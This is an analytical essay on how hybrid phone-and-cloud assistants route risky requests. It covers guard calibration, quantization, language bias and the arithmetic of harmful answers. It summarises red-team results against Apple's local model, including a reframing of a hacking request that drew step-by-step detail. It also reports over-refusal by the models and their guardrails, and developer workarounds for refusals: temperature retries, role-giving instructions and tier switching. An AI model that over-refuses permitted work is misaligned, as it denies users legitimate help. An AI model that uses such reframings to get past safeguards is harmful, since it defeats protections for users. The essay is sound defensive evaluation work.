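In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models, most of which now have successors. The lowest average expected calibration error was 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on answers, and several guards made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence. Overconfidence is especially harmful when the threshold for escalation is low. If a guard gives a score of 0.001 to a group of requests of which 4% are risky, a threshold of 0.02 keeps them all on the phone, including the risky ones.

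A draft check can also become less well calibrated when the developer replaces the model that writes the drafts. In the study, the original Llama Guard had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 10.5% on answers from Llama 2 and 49.4% on answers from Solar.

Developers usually correct a guard classifier's calibration with temperature scaling, which divides its raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. They pick the constant that best fits a set of labelled examples. This makes an overconfident guard's probabilities less extreme but doesn't change how it ranks requests, so it can't improve a signal that ranks them badly. A score that gave every request the average failure rate would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which requests to escalate. In Younesi's tests, token uncertainty had a much lower calibration error than the full set of signals (0.078 against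 0.212), although it barely separated failures from successes.

Compression can spoil a calibration that was good on the original model. When Khan and colleagues simulated storing the 0.6-billion-parameter model's weights in 6 bits, accuracy did not fall. At 4 bits, a common setting on phones, accuracy fell from 49.4% to 35.1%, and the calibration error was 0.33, meaning that confidence and accuracy differed by 33 percentage points on average. The simulation used the simplest rounding method, and better methods do less damage. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) reports that compression frequently worsens calibration as well as accuracy.

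*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found smaller effects. Average confidence barely changed in most cases, with exceptions such as a 13% drop for a 4-bit version of Llama 2 on a dataset about toxicity, which a safety rule has to judge. In its review of earlier studies, *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports that one common 4-bit method most affects the cases where the full model was already uncertain. Many of those cases will lie near the threshold of a rule based on uncertainty.

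The remedy is to set the threshold on the compressed model that users will run. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) did this for three models and kept the error rate below its 10% target at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Compression had a greater effect on the share of questions the models answered themselves. On a phone, a recalibrated rule could therefore keep its error rate down by escalating more often.

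Confidence is also a less reliable guide to accuracy when the language changes. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on the same questions in 14 languages. The models return a probability for each possible decision, such as whether a request is harmful. Outside English, accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points on average, but confidence fell by only 1.8. A confidence threshold that made accepted answers 95% accurate in English made them 90% accurate in Tamil, which doubled the error rate. Overconfidence grew most on safety questions in Swahili, by 11.6 points compared with English. These models had at least 26 billion parameters, and there is little reason to expect a phone's smaller guard model to do better.

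Du and colleagues could restore the accuracy with a few hundred labelled examples in each language, but with the threshold that restored 95% accuracy in Tamil, the models accepted only 60% of their own answers, compared with 85% in English. A hybrid assistant with this rule would escalate 40% of Tamil requests and 15% of English ones, so Tamil speakers would wait more often and send more of their data to a server.

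*One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) recommends a separate threshold for each language, never one fitted to data pooled across languages. It warns that software is worse at identifying languages with little training data, so the rule may apply the wrong threshold. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes how a guard can learn to treat a non-Latin script as a sign of danger. This would cause needless escalations, whereas overconfidence causes the device to miss requests it should escalate.

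### Why a confident answer can still be harmful

Even a perfectly calibrated uncertainty score measures only the local model's chance of being wrong, which is one part of risk. The threshold example also depended on how much harm a bad answer would do and how likely the larger model was to give one.

The on-device model's uncertainty may not indicate whether a request is harmful. If someone asks how to make a poison, the correct answer is the harmful one, and a model that knows the chemistry has little reason to be uncertain. A rule that escalates requests when the model is uncertain could send a muddled recipe to the cloud for review and leave an accurate one on the phone.

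Experiments on hidden states suggest that models also represent harmfulness separately from whether they are likely to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that hidden states at the end of a user's request cluster mainly by whether the request is harmful, while those slightly later, just before the answer begins, cluster by whether the model will refuse. A model may therefore comply with a request that its earlier hidden states indicate is harmful. A probe at the earlier position could escalate such a request even if the local model was about to answer it. The paper reports that a guard based on this principle was at least comparable to a version of Llama Guard trained for the same task.

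There is some evidence that uncertainty tracks harm. *Safety Instincts* (2025) tested four models on 1,000 jailbreak attempts, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and found that refusals had consistently lower entropy than harmful answers. This may not help much with escalation, because an escalation rule has to separate harmful answers from harmless ones, not only from refusals. Refusals tend to use stock phrases, which are easy to predict, and a harmless short story would probably have high entropy too. The experiment also covered only attacks, not sincere questions about medicines. Neither study measured how often a small model gives a harmful answer with high confidence, which is what a designer would most need to know.

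Some papers on recent routers for phones and servers mention risk, but the routers don't measure it. *ConsRoute* (2026) describes its cloud model as suited to "complex or high-risk queries", yet its router predicts whether the device model's answer would be consistent with a larger model's. This prediction is more useful than uncertainty alone because it takes the larger model into account, but the router gives no extra weight to disagreements where a wrong answer could injure someone.

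### Passing hard safety judgments to a larger guard

A phone can also send the safety judgment to a larger model and let the local model write the answer. In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied when a small guard model should hand a case to a larger one. They paired the 1-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3. In one example, a user asked for the quickest way to dispose of a body in the video game *Hitman*. The small guard labelled the exchange harmful, while the larger one correctly labelled it safe.

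Lee and colleagues marked each training example as hard if the small guard was wrong and the large one was right. They then trained a small network to recognize hard examples from the small guard's hidden state at the last token. On one test set, the small guard had an F1 score of 0.670 and the large one 0.705. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful cases caught, and a perfect score is 1. An ideal router would have reached 0.810 while using the large guard on only 5.09% of the examples. It would have beaten the large guard because the small one was sometimes right when the large one was wrong.

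The actual router recovered part of this. Lee and colleagues also measured how well it picked out the hard examples, and its F1 averaged 0.496 over six datasets. A rule that escalated whenever the small guard's entropy exceeded 0.5 averaged 0.347, although it beat the router on one dataset. Temperature scaling cut the entropy rule's score to 0.166. Lee and colleagues explain that entropy can show when the small guard may be wrong but not whether the large guard would be right, so an entropy rule escalates many cases where the large guard doesn't help. Their own router learned only from its training examples, so it too may do worse on unfamiliar requests. They ran both guards on a data-centre processor, so a phone version would also have to wait for the network.

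McKenzie and colleagues used a different rule to combine their probes with larger language models. They sent the larger model the cases whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged the two scores. At a given computing budget, the combination generally did better than either part alone. The rule leaves the highest and lowest scores to the probe, which makes sense when the system only has to classify a request, but not when it also has to answer it. A probe may be able to identify a question about a suspected overdose as high-stakes without a second opinion, but the user still needs the better model to answer it.

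### A third choice between phone and cloud

Younesi's system, StepGate, adds a local recheck between answering on the phone and escalating. It is for agents that operate other software, and it decides again at every step. A request to find a meeting and move it if the room is taken might begin with an easy search, continue with a hard choice between similar events and end with a change that affects other people.

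At each step the local model proposes an action. A small classifier estimates the probability that the action will fail, using token probabilities, the validity of the command, agreement between samples, earlier errors and the risk tier. The system then compares the estimate with two thresholds:

- Below the lower threshold, the phone carries out the action.
- Between the thresholds, the local model checks its proposal and may revise it once.
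- Above the upper threshold, the cloud model chooses the action.

Both thresholds are stricter for risky actions, so a command to delete a file needs a lower estimated chance of failure than a search does.

Younesi tested StepGate with a 1.5-billion-parameter local model and a 7-billion-parameter model standing in for the cloud. On 52 single actions, the local model alone succeeded 67.3% of the time and the larger model alone 92.3%. StepGate succeeded 82.7% of the time and escalated 30.8% of the actions. It reduced the number of actions that were both wrong and risky from 8 to 2, the same number as with the larger model alone. On 100 longer tasks, StepGate raised the success rate from 48% to 69% by sending 30% of the actions to the larger model. Sending a random 30% of the actions gave a 60% success rate, and StepGate's nine-point advantage over this could be due to chance (p = 0.108).

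The risk tiers made little visible difference. With the same number of escalations, a version without them completed just as many of the single actions and took one more step that was both wrong and risky. Younesi treats this result as inconclusive. The local recheck is also limited because a model that has overlooked the paracetamol in a cold remedy may well overlook it again.

SWARM-LLM checks risk and uncertainty separately. Its safety classifier runs first and sends any flagged request to the cloud, however easy it is. For other requests, the system measures a small model's uncertainty. It answers locally if uncertainty is low, compares answers from several small models if it is moderate, and uses the cloud if it is high or the small models disagree. In a test on only 50 prompts, the system sent 8 of the 10 safety prompts and 6 of the other 40 to the cloud. Dahshan and colleagues did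 not grade the answers to the safety prompts, so we don't know whether escalation made them safer. Still, escalating when either risk or uncertainty is high seems the right structure for a hybrid assistant, because a rule based on difficulty alone would leave easy but dangerous questions on the device.

### What a statistical guarantee assumes

Younesi and Dahshan both set their thresholds by experiment, with no guarantee about later requests. *RACER* (2026) provides a guarantee based on an acceptable rate of bad routing, α, that the designer chooses. It uses labelled examples to find a threshold that keeps the expected rate on a new request at or below α. This guarantee holds for any number of examples and requires no assumption about what the requests are like.

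A simple version for missed escalations would start from n requests that people have labelled as risky. The designer picks the highest threshold at which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α, where k is the number of these requests the rule fails to escalate and α is the target miss rate. With 99 examples and a target of 5%, the rule may miss 4. The probability that it misses the next risky request is then at most 5%. The examples must all be risky. If the designer counted misses as a share of all requests, and only 1% of requests were risky, a rule that never escalated anything would have a miss rate of 1% and meet a 2% target.

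These guarantees assume exchangeability, which means that the labelled requests and the next one were equally likely to arrive in any order. In practice, future requests have to come from the same mix as past ones. That mix changes when the assistant launches in another country, a new drug becomes popular or someone rewords requests to lower their scores. Younesi points out that successive steps of one task are not obviously exchangeable either.

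Bhatti and Vaddina show that a safety router's performance can depend heavily on this assumption. In their tests, routers beat even the best single model picked with hindsight when requests were chosen at random from familiar categories, but never when whole categories of harmful request were held back.

The guarantee is also an average. If a tenth of an assistant's risky requests were in Swahili, the overall miss rate could be 5% with a rate of 3% in the other languages and 23% in Swahili. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) notes that group-conditional methods would give a separate guarantee for each language, though each language would then need its own labelled examples.

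Regular recalibration would help with changes in the mix of requests, but it needs recent examples of risky requests that the rule failed to escalate. Those requests stayed on people's phones, where the developer can't see them. The developer could ask volunteers to share some of their local conversations, or send a small random sample of all requests to the cloud for labelling. People may be less willing to take part if their questions are sensitive.

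## How the local and cloud models differ in safety behaviour

Escalating a risky request helps only if the cloud tier handles it better than the local one. The cloud tier may do worse, because a server model that knows more chemistry may comply with a request that the phone's filters would have blocked. Outsiders have tested each of Apple's tiers, but with different prompts and for different faults, so the results can't be compared directly to measure the gap between the tiers.

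### Why the same request can get two answers

The local and server models may differ more on high-stakes questions than on plainly harmful requests. Answering a question about medication takes much more knowledge than recognizing that a request for a bomb recipe is dangerous. A model with 3 billion parameters can store fewer facts than a large server model, and it may not know the ingredients of a cold remedy. Apple (2025) wrote that its local model was not designed to be a chatbot for general knowledge. The server model can also write out reasoning steps, which might help it add up the paracetamol in two products. Apple's *Adding server-side intelligence with Private Cloud Compute* lists reasoning as unsupported on the device.

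The evidence mostly favours larger models. They were safer in the Zanzibar study of a medical assistant, and the larger Llama Guard had a slightly higher F1 score than the smaller one on a test set in the SafeRoute experiments. The F1 scores don't show whether the larger guard wrongly flagged fewer harmless prompts.

Training can also make the local and cloud models behave differently. Apple trained its 2025 local model by distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce another model's predictions, and trained the server model from scratch on 14 trillion tokens. It then trained both on human ratings of their answers. For individual features, Apple adds small sets of extra weights called adapters, whose training includes safety examples. The same local model might therefore treat the same text differently in two features. Apple specialized all the 2026 models it describes from a common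 base, which may have made their behaviour more similar.

Apple compressed the 2025 local model to 2 bits per weight, so that each weight could take only four values, and the server model to 3.56 bits. It trained the local model with this compression so that the model could adapt to the lost precision, and used adapters to recover some of the remaining loss in both models. On a test of school mathematics in several languages, compression lowered the local model's score by about 4.6% and the server model's by 2.7%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the local model's score rose by 1.5% and the server model's fell by 2.3%. Apple gives no such comparison for refusals. The Zanzibar study found that compression to 4 bits hardly affected safety, but compression to 2 bits is much more severe, and a model's refusals could change even if its test scores did not.

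Context length matters when the danger builds up over a long conversation. Someone might mention a liver condition early on and ask about painkillers an hour later. The server model has room for both messages, while the local model's shorter context may no longer include the first. Language could also matter. Apple evaluated both tiers' answers in the same groups of languages, but it uses separate guard models for particular languages, and some may be better than others.

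The tiers also change at different times. Apple's *SystemLanguageModel* lists three versions of the local model, for system releases 26.0 to 26.3, 26.4 and 27.0. People who put off an update keep the older version. A new server model needs no installation on the phone, so a safety fix could reach the cloud months before some phones. Dittmar and colleagues repeated some of their requests and found no change in the server model between December 2025 and early March 2026. Apple announced the new local model for 26.4 in February, and the gap between the tiers changed for people who installed it.

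### An outside test of the local tier

*A First Look* (2025) reports the security company CyCraft's June 2025 tests of the local model in the first beta of macOS 26. Apple has since replaced that model. CyCraft tried jailbreaks, prompt injection (here, a user message written to override the developer's instructions) and prompt extraction (an attempt to make the model reveal those instructions). In CyCraft's results, higher numbers are safer.

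| Model | Injection attempts blocked (of 196) | Jailbreak resistance (2,280 prompts) | Extraction resistance (300 queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's local model with its guardrails | 70.4% | 99.5% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 69.5% | 95.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.1% | 92.9% | 44.1% |

Apple's model blocked 138 of the injection attempts, about two more than GPT-4.1-nano, which is no real difference. Qwen3-4B, an open model small enough for a laptop, also scored 69.5%. It beat Llama-3.2-3B by 14 points although the two are close in size, so size alone can't explain the results. GPT-4.1-nano runs on OpenAI's servers and did no better than Qwen3-4B, so a designer who sends requests to a small cloud model may gain little protection.

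The jailbreak result depends heavily on Apple's guardrails, the filters around the model. CyCraft gave full marks whenever the guardrails stopped a prompt, and they stopped most prompts before the model wrote anything. CyCraft describes no similar filters around the comparison models. The score therefore applies to the local model and its filters together, and can't show how the model would behave alone. The tests also contained no set of harmless requests, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100% for jailbreaks.

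CyCraft then had another language model repeatedly rewrite 50 harmful requests, using the Apple model's responses to improve each attempt. In 13 of the 50 runs, Apple's model gave technical detail that an attacker might find useful. For example, one run turned a request for a plan to hack a government database into a request for a simulated attack to support cybersecurity policy. Apple's model supplied a step-by-step framework, and the guardrails did not block it. A security teacher could have asked for the same thing, so CyCraft judged the answers by hand and did not report a simple success rate.

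CyCraft also tested Apple's advice to write key words in the developer's instructions in capital letters. The share of injection attempts blocked rose from 70.4% to 76.0% (from 138 prompts to 149), which CyCraft calls a significant gain. But the net gain of 11 could mean that 11 prompts were newly blocked and none were lost, or that 30 were newly blocked and 19 were no longer blocked, which would be much weaker evidence.

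### Apple's guard models and false refusals

The local tier can refuse in two ways. Its guardrails scan the input and output for content such as self-harm, violence and sexual material, and raise a `guardrailViolation` error if they find any. The language model can also decline because of its training. The guardrails blocked CyCraft's question about how to make a bomb, but CyCraft got an answer when it asked how to make tea. The guardrail for text is probably the 300-million-parameter classifier that Simon found on his Mac, which is a tenth the size of Apple's standard local model.

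Developers complained of false alarms during the first betas. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive*, a discussion on Apple's developer forum, one developer reported that many mainstream political articles failed. Another said that the guardrails rejected more than half of their prompts about camping, including some about purifying water. In the third beta, even "What is the capital of France?" failed for one developer, although the same question about fictional Gondor worked. The fourth beta fixed that. People are more likely to post when they have a problem, so we can't use these reports to estimate how common false refusals were.

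An Apple engineer apologized and asked developers for examples and for their language and region, which affect the guardrails. The engineer also suggested a permissive setting that turns the guardrails off when an app transforms existing text, as a news summarizer does. This makes sense because a summary of a murder report can be harmless, but it also means the guardrails won't catch a summary that makes dangerous instructions easier to follow.

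The permissive setting works only when the model writes plain text. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, the developer of a snooker app reports that a question about the player Judd Trump set off the guardrails. With the permissive setting, the app could answer in a paragraph, but it failed when the model had to fill in a structured player card, because the default guardrails still apply to structured output.

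The permissive setting also does not remove the model's own refusals. *Foundation Models*, another forum thread, describes an app that summarized users' records of their blood glucose and menstrual cycles. It worked on iOS 26, but on the second beta of iOS 27 the model refused every prompt, even with the permissive setting. In *Model w/ Guardrails Disabled Still Frequently Refuses to Summarize Text*, a developer reports similar refusals for political stories and rumours about Apple.

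An update can make the guardrails block less while the model itself refuses more. According to Apple's *Foundation Models updates*, the February 2026 release made the guardrails less likely to block benign content. Yet in *Plenty of LanguageModelSession.GenerationError.refusal errors after 26.4 update*, one developer reports that refusals rose from almost none to roughly 30% of requests. Both accounts may be right, because the errors in that thread came from the model rather than the guardrails, and Apple replaced the model in the same release. *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently* reports an increase in guardrail errors around version 26.5, for which Apple lists no new model, so Apple may update the guardrails separately.

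False refusals can also lead people to use models with weaker safeguards. In the first of these discussions, a developer's personal journal triggered the guardrails because it described a violent crime against a friend. The developer considered passing such entries to another downloaded model, which might have had no comparable filters.

The cloud tier has guardrails too. One developer got frequent guardrail errors from PCC when analysing harmless songs, and identical requests failed only some of the time. In *Rate limit from SensitiveContentAnalysisML never lifts when using PCC*, a developer traced a limit on image requests to one of Apple's content-checking components, and restarting the app cleared the limit. This suggests at least part of the check runs on the device. If a local guard screens requests on their way to PCC, escalating a harmless request that the guard has already blocked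 won't get it answered.

### Tests of the cloud model

Dittmar and colleagues sent their own prompts to PCC from a modified Mac to test the 2025 server model on MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with more answer choices. The model did better when told to reason step by step than when given five worked examples. With the examples, it scored noticeably below Apple's published result. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, near the top of a public leaderboard, was 16.7% to 22.8% ahead on MMLU, and the leading models were further ahead on MMLU-Pro.

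In biology and health, the model tended to pick several answers when the test allowed only one, which would matter to someone with a health question. In engineering, physics and chemistry, it was more likely to reason in a loop, return nothing or produce garbled text. When it looped, the median wait was 22 seconds, including network time. A user whose question is escalated can therefore wait and still not get a usable answer.

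The researchers also looked at the model's moral leanings. An ordinary personality questionnaire failed because the model tended to agree with any statement, saying it preferred working in groups and also working alone. On questions about moral values, it put care and fairness first and weighted the rest fairly evenly. ChatGPT put less weight on authority and loyalty.

Dittmar and colleagues gave Apple's model, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek 31 versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to divert a runaway trolley from one victim to another. The models disagreed on 14. All four chose to kill one cat to save five lobsters, but spared the cat when it was named Henry. When it was named Catzilla, only Apple's model chose to kill it. The researchers suggest that Apple's model may be more easily swayed by how a prompt describes someone, but a single answer is weak evidence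 for this.

The model declined to choose between identical résumés under names associated with different racial groups. When forced to choose, it always picked the first résumé. It showed no preference based on names, but a recruiter who relied on it would favour whichever candidate was listed first.

These comparisons are all with other companies' cloud models, not with Apple's local one, and none measures how often the model helps with a harmful request. A model can have balanced moral views and still give dangerous advice about medicines. A designer therefore can't use these results to determine whether sending a risky request from an iPhone to PCC would make the answer safer.

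### When a conversation changes tier

An app can now move between Apple's tiers partway through a conversation. Apple's *What’s new in iOS 27* describes Dynamic Profiles, which let a developer change the model, its tools and its instructions within one continuous session. Suppose a health app answers short questions on the phone and sends requests for tables to PCC:

1. The user asks the paracetamol question, and the local model refuses because it treats health topics too cautiously.
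2. The user tries again with "Make a table of the paracetamol I've had today and when I can have more." The app switches to PCC, which answers at length.
3. The user asks, "I've had some wine, does that matter?" The app goes back to the local model.

In *Dynamic profile switching*, Ravi asked Apple what happens to the context in such a switch, and an Apple engineer replied that the profiles share one transcript by default. So at step 2 the cloud model receives the original question, the written refusal and the new request. It doesn't receive the local model's hidden states or a guard's risk score unless the developer finds a way to send them. The transcript shows that the local model refused, but it may not show why. If the guardrails had stopped the first request, the result would have been an error instead of a written refusal, so the app might need to add a note about it.

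Switching back to the phone is harder because the transcript may no longer fit. The engineer said a transcript over the local model's limit causes an error, and recommended handling this with a modifier called `historyTransform` on the local profile. Developers have to decide what to keep. A health app should keep every drug, dose and time, even if it drops most of the rest of the conversation, so that the local model doesn't receive the question about wine without those details.

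A new session contains nothing from earlier ones unless the app's developer copies it in. Dittmar and colleagues found that PCC's answers did not depend on earlier requests. This is good for privacy, but a person whom the cloud model has refused can start again with no record of the refusal. The device could keep its own record and attach it to later requests, but this would somewhat reduce the user's privacy.

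In the example, the second request might succeed because it went to another model, because the wording was different, or by chance. The developer whose refusals rose to 30% found that about 80% of the refused requests succeeded on a retry with a slightly different temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. In *26.4 Foundation Model rejects most topics*, one suggestion for avoiding refusals is to write instructions that give the model a role that clearly permits the task, such as a newsroom expert who helps people understand articles. A profile switch can replace the instructions as well as the model, and either change could turn a refusal into an answer.

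This makes a local refusal an awkward signal for escalation. An app that sent every refused request to the cloud would get answers to many harmless ones, including the health summaries that failed on iOS 27. It would also give each harmful request a second chance of being answered, by a model that may know more. If the app reported the refusals to the server, the server could reduce this danger by checking those requests more strictly.

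The switch from the cloud model to the local one isn't always deliberate. *What signal should drive fallback for PrivateCloudComputeLanguageModel* describes an app that used Private Cloud Compute (PCC) first and the local model as a fallback. PCC answered one request normally, then rejected the next without warning for exceeding a rate limit. A user in the middle of a medical conversation could be moved to the weaker local model in the same way.

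### A paired test of the two tiers

A tester could measure how often the tiers disagree by sending the same prompts to each one and comparing the results prompt by prompt. Apple's one-line switch between models makes this easy to set up in an app. The prompts should include harmful requests, high-stakes questions such as the paracetamol one, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Each prompt needs a new session, and the language and software version should stay the same. Graders should judge the answers without knowing which tier produced them. The tester should also record whether each failure came from the guardrails or the model.

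The invented example near the start had 40 harmful answers from the local model and 10 from the cloud model in a thousand requests. They might divide like this:

| | Cloud answer harmful | Cloud answer not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Local answer harmful | 4 | 36 |
| Local answer not harmful | 6 | 954 |

Escalating every request would prevent 36 harmful answers but cause 6 that the local model would have avoided. A perfect escalation rule would keep those 6 requests on the local model and reduce the total to 4, compared with 10 for the cloud model alone. But if the local model had also given harmful answers to all 10 prompts where the cloud model did, no rule could have got below 10. The totals of 40 and 10 are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires comparing the two models' answers to each prompt.

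McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the prompts on which the tiers disagree. If b is the number on which only the local answer is harmful and c the number on which only the cloud answer is, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (36 − 6)² / (36 + 6) ≈ 21.4

If neither tier were more prone to harmful answers, a value above 3.84 would occur only about 5% of the time. The tester would make a second table for refusals of harmless prompts, because a tier can do well in one and badly in the other.

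Since identical requests can get different answers, the tester should also run each prompt several times on each tier. If the local model gave inconsistent answers to 4% of prompts, a 4% disagreement between the tiers might be mostly chance. Repeats would take time on PCC, where Dittmar and colleagues reached a daily limit after roughly 1,000 requests with one access token. As few as 400 consecutive requests a day could get a token blocked for a month or two.

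Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* recommends a similar comparison for other purposes, in which developers record an old model's output and compare it with the new model's. Developers who do this, or who test both tiers before choosing one, are comparing answers for their own app, so they have little reason to publish the results or include harmful requests.

Nobody seems to have published a safety test that gives Apple's local and server models the same prompts, though a small one could easily have gone unnoticed. According to Learn Prompting's *Apple's Ethical AI*, Apple reported that an earlier generation of both models had lower violation rates than leading competitors. Those results compare each model with outside models, so they don't show which prompts the two handled differently.

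*Shortcuts & On-Device Apple Intelligence* (Boalch, 2026) describes one user's accidental comparison of Apple's cloud and local models in an automation that named screenshots. The automation worked with the cloud model on Private Cloud Compute (PCC). When Boalch switched it to the local model with the same prompt, the model refused, saying it could not assist with requests that might be "harmful, inappropriate, or offensive".

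## How routing errors add up to harmful answers

Boalch's two models disagreed about a single prompt. To estimate what such differences do across millions of requests, a designer needs four numbers:

- π, the share of all requests that are harmful
- r, the share of those harmful requests that the rule escalates
- q_C, the share of the escalated ones that get a harmful answer from the cloud model
- q_L, the share of the missed ones that get a harmful answer from the local model

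A harmful request can lead to a harmful answer in two ways. The rule may escalate it, with probability r, and the cloud model may then answer harmfully, with probability q_C. Or the rule may miss it, with probability 1 − r, and the local model may answer harmfully, with probability q_L. No request goes both ways, so the two probabilities add. Multiplying by π gives the number of harmful answers per request:

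H = π[r·q_C + (1 − r)·q_L]

The designer needs a separate set of the four numbers for high-stakes questions, such as the one about paracetamol, and can then add the two totals. The formula also assumes that the phone can reach the cloud. If the connection is lost, a question routed to the larger model gets a local answer or no answer.

In an invented example, an assistant receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.5% are harmful. The routing rule sends 90% of the harmful requests to the cloud model, which answers 2% of them harmfully. The local model handles the other 10% and answers 30% of those harmfully.

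| | Harmful requests | Rate of harmful answers | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated to the cloud model | 4,500 | 2% | 90 |
| Missed and answered on the phone | 500 | 30% | 150 |
| Total | 5,000 | | 240 |

If the two error rates held for all 5,000 harmful requests, the local model alone would give 1,500 harmful answers and the cloud model alone would give 100, a difference of 1,400. The hybrid prevents 1,260 of those 1,400, or 90%, which equals r. The share prevented always equals r when each model's error rate on the harmful requests it receives is the same as its rate on all harmful requests. The hybrid then prevents π·r·(q_L − q_C) harmful answers per request, out of a possible π·(q_L − q_C).

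The 10% of harmful requests that the rule misses produce well over half of the harmful answers. Raising r to 95% would prevent 70 of these 240 answers, while halving the cloud model's error rate would prevent 45. The designer should therefore work on the rule or the local model before improving the cloud model.

### Most escalations are false alarms

Suppose the rule also escalates 2% of the 995,000 harmless requests, or 19,900. The cloud tier then receives 24,400 escalated requests, and only 18.4% of them are harmful, even though the rule routes 98% of harmless requests and 90% of harmful ones correctly.

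The proportion of escalated requests that are harmful depends heavily on the base rate, π. With the same rule, it would be 2.2% if π were 0.05%, and 70.3% if π were 5%. A cloud model that treated escalation as a sign of bad intent and refused every escalated request would turn away 19,900 harmless requests in the example.

Test sets can hide the problem because they contain far more harmful prompts than ordinary traffic probably does. In the small experiment by Dahshan and colleagues, 10 of the 50 prompts were safety prompts, as were 8 of the 14 sent to the cloud. If safety prompts made up 0.5% of traffic (π = 0.5%), and the rule escalated safety prompts and other prompts at the same rates as in the test, only 2.6% of escalations would be safety prompts. Some of the other escalations would still be useful because they would be hard questions.

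Base rates also determine how good a rule has to be. Uddin and Bauer (2026), in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, count a routing failure when the cheap model answers wrongly and the expensive one would have been right. Let u be the share of all requests for which this is true, and α the largest share the designer will accept among requests that stay with the cheap model. The rule must then keep other requests at least C times as often as these, where

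C = u(1 − α) / ((1 − u)α)

For one of Uddin and Bauer's older models on a test of general knowledge, u was 73.2% and α was 20%. That gave a C of 10.92, which they consider practically out of reach. In the invented example, u is at most 0.15%, because the local model would give 1,500 harmful answers to a million requests. With α at 1%, C is about 0.15, so a phone that never escalated a request would meet the guarantee. For the guarantee to require any escalation, the designer would have to set α far lower. At an α of 0.015%, C would be about 10.

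### When the rule and the local model share a blind spot

In the formula, q_L must be measured on the missed requests alone. Testers usually measure the local model on a whole set of harmful prompts, and the average can be misleading. Suppose the local model answers 60% of the 500 missed requests harmfully. They then produce 300 harmful answers instead of 150, and the total rises from 240 to 390. The rule still escalates 90% of harmful requests, and the local model's average over all harmful requests can still be 30%.

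This could easily happen, because the same feature of a request can cause both the rule and the model to fail. The question about "those white tablets" contains no drug name for the rule to match or ingredient for the local model to check. If the local model misinterprets a request, a probe on its hidden states may also misclassify that request.

The rule's misses and the local model's failures can also overlap less than they would by chance. If the rule missed only requests that the local model refuses 95% of the time, those requests would add 25 harmful answers, for a total of 115. A designer could aim for this by training the rule to recognize requests that the local model fails to refuse, as well as harmful topics.

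Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact probability that two safeguards both fail on the same input. If they fail at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, then

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ is the rule's 10% miss rate and p₂ is the local model's 30% average failure rate. With no correlation, both fail on 3% of the 5,000 harmful requests, which gives the original 150 harmful answers on the phone. A correlation of 0.22, which many researchers would call weak, raises this to 6%, or 300 harmful answers.

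*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this kind of overlap in checks on commands that AI agents propose to run. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 commands that should have been blocked. If their misses were independent, 1.1% of the commands would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. A set of 174 fixed text patterns missed 13.4%, more than either judge. Yet only 1.3% got past both the patterns and one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected with independent misses.

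This suggests that a list of fixed topics could complement a small language model better than a second small language model would, even if the list is less accurate by itself. But Yang studied commands rather than conversations, and could not determine how much of the judges' overlap arose because some commands are hard for any judge. On a collection from outside the project, the patterns missed more than half of the dangerous commands and overlapped more with the judges.

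Lee and colleagues derive a limit on how much their router's mistakes can raise its average loss when it chooses between two guard models. A guard's loss is higher when it gives the correct label a lower probability. The router's average loss exceeds an ideal router's by at most M√P, where P is the probability that the two routers choose differently and M is the root-mean-square difference between the two guards' losses. The limit depends on the square root of P because the router's mistakes may fall on exactly the cases where the choice matters most. If the router chooses wrongly 1% of the time, the limit is therefore a tenth of M rather than a hundredth.

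### Why the tiers' error rates do not multiply

In the example, 5,000 harmful requests lead to 240 harmful answers. A designer who sees the cloud model as a second line of defence might multiply the two error rates (30% of 2% is 0.6%) and wrongly expect only 30.

Multiplying failure rates suits safeguards in series, where every request meets all of them and harm occurs only if they all fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers a case in which several safety techniques each fail once in a hundred times, and puts the chance that they all fail together at one in ten billion if their failures are independent. In a hybrid assistant with a router, only one model answers each request, so the cloud model can't correct the on-device model's answer to a request it never received.

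The figure of 30 would be right if the two models failed independently and the routing rule always chose a model with a harmless answer when there was one. Real models don't fail independently. In Bhatti and Vaddina's paired tests, a model picked at random from a pair gave harmful output 33.2% of the time. If failures had been independent, both models would have given harmful output on about 11% of requests. They both did so on 15.7%, which is the lowest rate any routing rule could have reached.

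Related models may share even more failures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that accurate models do so more than weak ones. Two Llama models, one based on the other, gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. These questions had right and wrong answers and were not harmful requests, but Apple's local and cloud models, which have a common base, may still share more failures than models from two different companies would.

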